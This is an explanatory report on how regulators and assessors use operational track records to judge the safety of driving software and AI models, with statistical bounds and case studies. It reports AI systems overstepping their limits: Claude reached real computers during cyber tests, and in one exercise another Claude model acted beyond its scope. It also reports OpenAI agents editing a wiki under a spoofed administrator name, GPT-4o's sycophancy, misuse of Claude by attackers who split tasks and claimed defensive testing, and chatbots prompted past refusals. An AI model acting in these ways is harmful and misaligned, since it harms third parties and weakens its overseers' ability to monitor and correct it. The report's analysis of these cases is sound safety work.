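Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, partly solved the problem of changing environments. They were considering systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. These systems handle several classes of event, and engineers test each class in proportion to how often they expect it. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated events to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. If the real mix of events differs from the tested mix, the claim no longer follows.

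Bishop and Povyakalo find a new limit by assuming the worst case, in which all the risk that the tests could not exclude lies in the class that has grown most relative to its number of tests. They divide each class's new share of use by its old share, take the largest ratio, S, and count only N/S of the N tests as relevant.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which are of a rare class. If use matches the tests, the 95% limit is 1 failure in 1,000. If the rare class then grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, S is 51. That would put the limit at 51 in 1,000, though an exact calculation gives 40. Adding 300 tests of the rare class, a tenth of the original effort, would have kept the limit to about 2.2 in 1,000.

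The same method works for the two languages. Suppose nobody abroad had come to harm in ten million conversations. The rule of three would put the risk there below 0.03 per 100,000. But language 2 grows from 1% of use abroad to 80% at home, so S is 80 and the ten million conversations count as only 125,000 at home, which raises the limit to 2.4 per 100,000. The third language had no share of use abroad, so S is infinite and none of the conversations count. The limit is then at least as high as that language's share of home use, as in the earlier calculation.

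Some engineering standards, such as the international standard IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems, avoid such calculations by accepting past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, because small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do. The old record should therefore still count, but for less than before.

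Salako and colleagues also describe a case where a change of setting favours the product. If difficult conditions were more common in the earlier setting, the same weighted sum shows that the risk in the new setting should be no higher. A maker that launched first in a country where 80% of people used language 2, and recorded 8.2 harms per 100,000 conversations, could reasonably expect fewer in a country where 1% do. Launching in the harder market first gives later regulators better evidence, but it exposes the first users to more risk. The argument fails if the maker has misjudged which conditions are difficult.

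New versions raise a further problem because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Starting the record again from zero after a failure and a repair discards the evidence that the product can fail. Keeping the whole record and assuming that the repair changed nothing can therefore be more cautious, a result that *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) credits to Littlewood and Wright.

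Suppose a product must be shown to have a risk below 1 in 1,000, and it fails on its 100th test. Proving this would take about 4,600 further clean tests if the failure is counted, but only 3,000 if testing starts again from zero.

### What prior evidence can add

A regulator usually has some opinion of the risk before it examines the record, perhaps from seeing the design, the laboratory tests and the foreign assessment. *Bayesian* methods combine this prior knowledge with the record. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible level of risk, then updates these probabilities as results come in. But few people can honestly assign all those probabilities. If they choose a probability curve for convenience, it may contain assumptions that nobody has defended, and when the data contain no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

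*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the least favourable result among all the sets of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

They return to Kalra and Paddock's question, but with an assessor who is already 90% confident that a self-driving car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the other 10% is the probability that the car is just slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that the car is safe are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the record has to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1. Over 69 million miles, the safe car would almost certainly kill nobody, while the worse one would have a 47% chance of killing nobody.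 A clean record over that distance is thus about 2.1 times as likely with the safe car, so 69 million miles are enough, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds are 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Prior evidence can replace three-quarters of the driving, but a cautious assessor with weak prior evidence needs more miles than the rule of three requires.

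Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system could justify the 90%, if it stops the car safely and engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. A developer's past success is a much weaker basis. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if one starts with no opinion about a method, and it has worked on all of *n* earlier products, the chance that it works on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But a success here means a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and showing that by driving alone would take about 27 billion miles without a death for each of the eight.

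Zhao and colleagues then move the car from city A, where it has driven 69 million miles without a death, to city B. That distance was enough in city A. The distance it must drive in city B without a death depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous for the car than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
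| 80% | About 170 million |

A one-in-a-hundred doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required because the record in A does not reduce it. In the least favourable case, the doubt is that the car is nearly perfect in A but worse than human drivers in B. Such a car would also be expected to have a clean record in A.

In the 80% case, city B needs more driving than A did, even though A had no earlier record to draw on. This is because the assessor had strong prior evidence about the car in A, but in B has only the 80% belief to connect the two cities. If the evidence about the design also applies directly to B, the assessor should add it to the calculation.

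A very long record in A can weaken the case for safety in B. If the car drove tens of billions of miles in A without a death, the assessor would suspect that it was doing better than its engineering goal, perhaps because something about A suited it unusually well. The chance that A and B differ would then look larger. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". The effect depends on an extremely cautious choice of prior beliefs, and at 99% confidence it would not make new driving in B necessary until the record in A had passed roughly 14 billion miles, which few products will reach.

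Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same approach to a car that keeps its software and its city but moves from winter to summer. They object to the common practice of either reusing a whole record or discarding it. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car meets a strict target in each season, and 90% confident that it performs no worse in summer than in winter. The aim is to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 traffic situations in summer.

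After 200 summer situations without a failure, confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would, a ratio of roughly eight to one. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer resembles winter.

That makes the 90% the most important number in the example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on the share of difficult situations, such as rain and poor visibility, which falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. This fall is a good reason to expect summer to be safer, but the 90% can't be calculated from it. An assessor who worried about glare or children playing in the street during the school holidays might choose a lower figure. The researchers plan to base the figure on a measured comparison of the two seasons in later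 work.

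## How have regulators treated driving software that was used abroad first?

When Tesla brought its driving software to Europe, the software changed along with the cities it drove in. The system, which Tesla until recently called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on most kinds of road while the driver watches the traffic and stays ready to take over. Americans have been able to use versions of it since late 2020. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence file the company prepared for European regulators, puts total use at 6.5 billion miles worldwide.

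No American authority approved the system before people started using it. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. In the European Union, a national authority must give approval in advance. European regulators could therefore look at a record of American use, but they had no American assessment to consult.

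### The Dutch review

United Nations Regulation 171 is the common European rule for software that helps with driving while a human supervises. Tesla's FSD does not fully comply, so the company asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on motorways and one on other roads. A third would let it start them even when its sensors suggest that the driver isn't paying attention. The remaining two concern hard cornering and driving above the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

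Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's law on vehicle approval, allows approval of new technology that existing rules do not fit. The maker has to show that the technology is at least as safe as current requirements demand, according to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport authority. One country's authority examines the technology and can grant a provisional approval valid only in that country. Other countries may recognise this approval while they wait for a committee of all 27 member states to vote on approval for the whole EU.

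Tesla chose the Netherlands, and RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. The programme included over 4,500 test scenarios on tracks and more than 13,000 rides with customers, according to Electrek (2026). RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the agency carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment and used data from 1.8 million kilometres that FSD had driven in Europe. The agency compared these data with data from recent Teslas that lacked FSD but met European safety rules, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026.

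When RDW announced the approval, it wrote that the American version of FSD "is NOT comparable" to the European one, because cars in the two places run different software with different functions. If that is right, the American miles fail the test of sameness, however many there are. But RDW did not list the differences, and the two versions presumably have a good deal in common. A regulator that knew what had changed could still give the American record some weight, as Salako and colleagues recommend for modified systems, but it is hard to say how much without that information.

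In April, RDW wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June it made the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe", which is the level of safety Article 39 requires.

Other countries are relying on the Dutch review, but emails that Reuters obtained raise some doubt about how independent it was. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, writes that Tesla argued its own test reports should be enough, without an RDW inspector travelling to witness the tests. RDW offered to watch some of them remotely. When Tesla objected to a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the agency did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". RDW says that its assessment was objective and independent, and that contact with the manufacturer is routine.

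### What Tesla's figures compare

Tesla told regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands that cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). Researchers who spoke to Reuters objected to the comparison because Tesla had counted only crashes that set off an airbag for its own cars, while the American total also included milder ones. Tesla had also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety equipment (NL Times, 2026, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*).

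The evidence file also contains a fairer comparison, with other Teslas, which shows a smaller advantage. Cars using FSD in North America had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. This means they drove 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between collisions. Compared with Teslas without those features, they drove 3.4 to 10 times as far. The first comparison is more useful to a European regulator because new cars in Europe must have emergency braking.

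Tesla admits that this comparison does not control for weather, time of day or traffic. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, so if they tend to take the wheel in heavy rain, manual driving will look more dangerous than it is. The people supervising FSD may also have prevented some of the crashes it appears to have avoided, so the figures depend on American drivers as well as the software.

One part of the file compares collision rates for FSD in North America with those for manual driving in Europe. Tesla presents this as support for safety "across diverse operating contexts", but the two groups differ in both driver and continent, so the difference in collision rates could come from the software or from the roads.

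Tesla did collect some evidence in Europe. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries and had no collision that the company attributed to the software. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers would report about 1.5 crashes over that distance, so an average driver would have no reported crashes about one time in five. Tesla's engineers were not average drivers, but the company compared them with ordinary owners who drove without FSD, according to a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). There were too few miles to compare crashes, so Tesla counted signs of risky driving, such as hard braking, honking and failure to use the indicator. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the method for Reuters. They considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger, and all of them said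 the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. American drivers would report about 28 crashes over the same distance. The Dutch figure would be impressive if it covered every crash, but RDW does not define a relevant incident or make clear whether FSD was switched on for all those kilometres. The distance is also far too short to assess the risk of death, since even the American rate would predict only about 0.16 deaths. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which at least improves the chance of catching problems.

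### Other European countries

Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate by mid-September. Popa (*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026) writes that none of the five ran its own tests, although Shahan (*Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*, 2026) reported in June that Tesla still had some tests to pass in Belgium. According to Jakobi (*Tesla Assisted Driving*), twelve countries had recognised the approval by 2 December, most recently Italy.

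Regulators' views of the American figures varied widely, according to 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. RDW said that its decision did not rest on marketing claims or outside statistics, but did not say whether it had checked the American numbers. A Norwegian official told Tesla owners that the company's statistics were hard to compare with official ones. But Greece cited American data when it announced that it planned to allow the system.

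Finland's regulator, Traficom, was more selective. It accepted tests and experience in other markets as evidence that the system copes with difficult weather and does not need lane markings, and it did not dispute the claimed safety benefits. But it wanted to know whether a Finnish driver could take back control on an icy road. With FSD on, the driver's hands may be off the wheel, so to correct a sudden mistake the driver must first grab a wheel that may already be turning. Traficom also looked at overtaking on Finland's two-way roads, where bends and hills hide oncoming traffic.

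These questions about foreign evidence are sensible, because millions of kilometres driven on flat Dutch roads between April and June include few icy bends, and a large American total may include many or hardly any. Traficom had also given Tesla several permits to test in Finland with Tesla's own drivers, but those drivers know the system well and may react faster than a customer would. By late June, Traficom had not decided whether to recognise the approval.

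A more general objection concerned speed. Drivers could set the original European version to go up to 50% above the detected limit. Tesla argued that the car needed some leeway because it sometimes misreads signs and could disrupt traffic by keeping strictly to the limit. Traficom pointed out that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland. France and Sweden were also concerned about speed.

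The other main concern is whether drivers pay attention, and American experience counts against Tesla here. Popa reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners sleeping or letting their attention wander while driving. Some owners fool the driver-monitoring camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. The videos show that people try to defeat the monitoring, and Europeans could use the same tricks, though the videos cannot show how common the problem is and the European software may monitor drivers better.

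Tesla's safety file is also confidential, at the company's request. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approvals and that it cannot always disclose the details. Another authority, Traficom, has been reviewing documents from the approval with RDW and Tesla, but outside researchers cannot check the main study on which a European decision would depend. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (April 2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected that a committee that meets in private could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on one national approval.

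### The EU vote

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and France have about a third of that population between them, so Tesla would be unlikely to get approval if both opposed it. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed quick approval in October, after his ministry and Tesla agreed that the car should exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%. The ministry also considered the name Full Self-Driving misleading, and Tesla offered to change it to Tesla Assisted Driving.

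RDW approved the lower speed margin in early November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres per hour, and warnings to pay attention come sooner.

These changes probably make the system safer, but the 24 million Dutch kilometres were driven with an earlier version. Most of that experience should still be relevant, because the new version mainly restricts what the old one could do. However, the earlier driving cannot show whether drivers respond to the new warnings. The product may also change again before the vote. According to Jakobi, a letter from the European Commission indicates that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary.

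The committee did not vote in October, when its agenda allowed 25 minutes for discussing Tesla (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*). It could vote at its next meeting, on 15 December. On 4 December, the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*). France had earlier opposed the system and then announced it would run its own tests. It has now asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

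A rejection would end the national approvals after six months. An approval would eventually help other carmakers too, because the EU would have to change its rules to fit the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the exemption, including some that may have no record of use anywhere.

### Waymo's American record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its safety record is easier to interpret than Tesla's because no human driver corrects the software. Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage and a list of crashes involving those cars, so outsiders can check its calculations.

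Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million such miles in a 2025 paper, driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January of that year. They took human crash rates from police records for the same areas and adjusted them to match the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They compared crashes of equal severity, such as Waymo's airbag crashes with human drivers' airbag crashes. They also allowed for human injury crashes not reported to the police.

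Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo reported reductions of about 90% for serious injuries and 80% for all injuries. This is strong evidence about injuries in the cities where the cars drove, but the distance is less than half the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a death rate as low as human drivers'.

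Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled its software in December to fix the problem. Nobody had been hurt, so a regulator abroad who looked only at injuries would have missed it.

### London and Tokyo

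Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in London the following year. It had begun collecting data in Tokyo in spring 2025, with drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu at the wheel. People drive on the left in both cities, and all of Waymo's American miles were on the right. In the terms of the statistical method, the American data has no overlap with driving in either city for maneuvers as basic as turning across oncoming traffic. The American record is probably still good evidence of how well the cars detect pedestrians, but much weaker evidence of whether they will check for them in the right place.

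Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel "safely and legally" without a human in control. The government must set safety principles under which such vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the human crash rate used in Waymo's figures, which includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. An 80% reduction from that rate may well meet the British standard, but someone would have to estimate how often careful drivers crash on British roads.

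The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot services under a separate permit from spring 2026. A taxi-like service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis. Under the Act, the authority granting the permit must consult the emergency services and consider what it could learn from the service about carrying disabled and older passengers, and injury rates from Phoenix do not help much with either task.

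Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023 and requires approval from two authorities. The transport ministry approves the vehicle's driving system and sets conditions for its use, such as places, speeds and weather. The prefecture's public safety commission then decides whether to permit the service. The operator must submit a plan covering where the vehicles will run and who will supervise them, and the commission asks the local mayor for an opinion. So even a driving system that the ministry has approved for one part of Japan does not automatically get permission to carry passengers in another.

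### WeRide in Abu Dhabi

The Chinese company WeRide had run a public robotaxi service in Guangzhou for about two years when it began trials in Abu Dhabi in 2021. Its cars in Abu Dhabi carried a safety operator who could take over if the software made a mistake. The United Arab Emirates gave WeRide a national licence for self-driving vehicles in 2023. In October 2025, WeRide received a permit to run a commercial service in Abu Dhabi with no safety operator on board, and it launched that service with Uber the next month.

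The authorities do not seem to have published how much weight they gave to the Chinese record. That record may have helped WeRide get permission to begin, but the company still spent about four years driving in Abu Dhabi before it could remove the safety operator. The local driving works rather like a bridging study for a drug. A safety operator soon finds out whether the software misreads local signs or brakes for blowing sand, but the regulator still depends on the record from China for evidence about fatal crashes.

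## What does an AI model's track record contain, and does it describe the same product?

After nine months in A, the maker of B's AI assistant would have plenty of data, but most of it would be what people typed and what the software replied, with very little on what happened to those people afterwards. A robotaxi that hits somebody usually leaves an injured person, a damaged car and a police report, whereas a chatbot that gives somebody the wrong drug dose leaves a few lines of text that look like any other answer.

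### What the company holds

| Record | Exposure it covers | Harms it can show | Who outside can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Stored conversations | Bad answers, if someone searches for them | Hardly anyone, unless the company or a law gives access |
| Abuse reports | Accounts and conversations that the company screens | Deliberate misuse that the screening recognises | Victims and security firms, for cases they know about |
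| User complaints | Everyone who could have complained | Harms that users notice and blame on the product | A regulator that also takes complaints directly |
| Incident reports | Usually unknown | Events that someone thought worth reporting | Anyone, once they are public |
| Outside tests | The questions or tasks in the test | Failures the testers thought to look for | Anyone who can repeat the test on the same version |

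Logs come closest to a full record of exposure, since they can show, for example, how many conversations concerned drug doses and in which languages. But they are incomplete, because some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no logs, and a developer that lets people download its model can't see how they use it.

Logs can reveal problems that few users would report. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people. The estimate does not show how many of them came to harm, or whether ChatGPT made things better or worse, because the logs record only the conversations.

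A company can miss incidents when it searches its own files. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found the three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that the search missed a batch. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, in that batch. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This review found the same four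 incidents and nothing else as serious.

The second search provides some reassurance, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The second search's designers also already knew what the four looked like.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR was more confident in the report's conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The January incident doesn't refute this evidence, because it happened in a test, without the safeguards that come with released models. But Anthropic took about seven months to find it, so an incident could also have gone unnoticed during those weeks of public use.

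Abuse reports have a different weakness, because abusers try to avoid detection. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing and split the work into harmless-looking tasks, so someone reading one task on its own might have seen nothing wrong.

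Companies tend to publish the attempts they stopped. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts" to use its models for bioweapons. This is good evidence that some people try and that the filters catch some of them, but it can't show how many got through. If the number of blocked attempts doubled, the cause could be more attackers or better filters.

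Public incident databases rely on what outsiders know. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database largely from news stories, and the OECD runs a monitor that picks out incidents from the news automatically. Both are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they can't supply a rate, because news stories rarely state how many people used the product, and many do not identify the version. They also miss events that no journalist hears about. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. In late May they were making some of their edits under an administrator's name with one letter swapped for a Cyrillic lookalike. OpenAI had apparently known for months by the time the public learned of this around the start of September, so a regulator who checked the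 databases in July would not have found it.

### What counts as the same assistant

Unlike a drug's name, an AI product's name usually doesn't refer to a fixed composition. The product combines a model with several other parts. The company writes *system instructions*, which tell the model how to behave and which users normally don't see. Filters and other safeguards check the model's inputs and outputs. The model may also have tools, such as web search, and the interface may let it remember earlier conversations. The company can change any of these overnight without changing the product's name.

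A model's behaviour can depend heavily on its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with live internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, this rate is a poor estimate of how often a customer's assistant would do the same, but it indicates how much depends on the safeguards. If the assistant's maker wants to sell it in B with lighter filters, B should give tests like this one more weight than the clean record in A.

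The same app may also behave differently for two people who open it on the same day. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes early work by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III on what chatbots tell voters. The researchers think it is too soon to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If answers do depend on the user, though, a tester with a new account may not see what a regular user sees.

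Some developers offer business customers dated versions of a model that stay fixed, and B could solve part of the problem by insisting on one. It would also need the dates of every change to the instructions, filters and tools, much as ETOPS approval depends on a document that fixes an aircraft's configuration. Without those dates, B might not know that it had the problem RDW described with Tesla, whose American and European software shared a name but differed.

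### The election test

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had a consulting firm ask seven chatbots real voters' questions. McQue (2026) covered the results for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in October's data were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

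Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of the research through the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had checked Claude's answers from that interface against those on the website and found them comparable.

Both statements could be true. A safeguard that stops Claude from endorsing candidates would not necessarily correct a wrong registration deadline, which was one of the errors IFPG found. IFPG's comparison is evidence against Anthropic's explanation, because the website should have done noticeably better if the missing safeguards had caused many of the errors. But the comparison was internal, and an outside reader would need the questions and both sets of answers to judge how close the "comparable" results were.

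The same problem had come up in 2024, when experts used developer interfaces to test five AI models on election questions. Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* reports their warning that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots. They added that other companies build their own services on the same interfaces. A voter who uses one of those services may get something closer to what IFPG tested than to what Anthropic's own website offers. The dispute is therefore about which real product IFPG's result describes.

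Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve Claude's replies to people who want voting advice. If the change worked, October's results may already understate the quality of those replies, but only a new test could show this.

To put the issue in proportion, the company used its logs and found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations sampled from 21 to 27 September. This frequency is helpful because a test shows only how often the chatbot fails when somebody asks. At that rate, Country A's smaller record of 150,000 conversations would contain about 15 such requests. But the figure is a poor measure of how often the worst errors could arise, because those concerned deadlines and procedures, which people can ask about without wanting a recommendation. September may also be a poor guide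 to the last days before an election.

NPR's reporters also ran a smaller test with five chatbots. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, which often included a claim that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as an estimate of how often chatbots recommend candidates, but it counts less against the finding that a few prompts could overcome the refusals, since many real voters are in a hurry too.

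### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The updated model also encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a new version of its model before release. The automated test results generally looked good. In a small trial, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new one. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test measured it. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings and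 released the new version.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT supplied slogans praising hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

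The trial had no way to detect sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped to cause the problem. Sycophancy was common in the new version, so the people in the trial had probably met it many times. A trial ten times as large, with the same measures, would presumably have produced the same result with more confidence. Wide release added people who were suspicious enough to probe the model and who told others what they found.

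OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the ratings are good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In future it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

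That last promise is the most useful one for a regulator abroad. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Someone who asked for "GPT-4o's record" would have received the combined records of several products, with the bad days in April averaged into months of better ones. OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. A foreign regulator with only a summary of OpenAI's logs is unlikely to have noticed this shift sooner.

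### What outsiders are allowed to read

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic concluded, among other things, that the risk from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after reading Anthropic's internal version, which included examples left out of the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on the withheld examples, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

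A regulator who had read only the public version would thus have trusted the monitoring too much, with no sign of what was missing. Few gaps would matter more, because low detection weakens a clean record more than almost anything else does. Jurkovic and colleagues call their own review "relatively lightweight", and they relied only on the internal report, without access to the records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts.

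On 5 November, METR published two further studies of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had much more access for these, but less of what it saw became public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

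Companies can withhold less than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it noted. Anthropic's reason for the later redactions also applies mainly to research methods, and would be much harder to use as a justification for hiding how often an assistant gave wrong drug doses or how many staff read the complaints. B's regulator is also better placed than METR to insist on seeing the full version, because it can refuse permission to sell until it does.

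### How long a record lasts

The rule of three also gives a waiting time. If people hold *m* conversations a day with an assistant, it takes 3/(d × p × m) days to have a 95% chance of recording at least one harm, where *p* is again the risk per conversation and *d* the detection rate. For a service with a million conversations a day, the waiting times are:

| The harm occurs once in | Every harm reaches the record | One harm in 100 reaches the record |
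|---|---|---|
| 100,000 conversations | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 1 million conversations | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10 million conversations | 30 days | 8 years |
| 100 million conversations | 10 months | 82 years |

In the right-hand column, about 300 people will have been harmed by the end of the wait however rare the harm is, because a rarer harm only makes the wait longer.

Few AI models stay current for ten months. Google released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Older models may stay on sale after a new release, but users then divide among them and each model's record grows more slowly. A model that handled a million conversations a day for seven weeks would have a record of 49 million. If nobody recorded a harm, but only one harm in 100 would be detected, the risk could still be as high as one harm in 163,000 conversations.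 A harm that takes six months of use to develop could not have appeared in those seven weeks.

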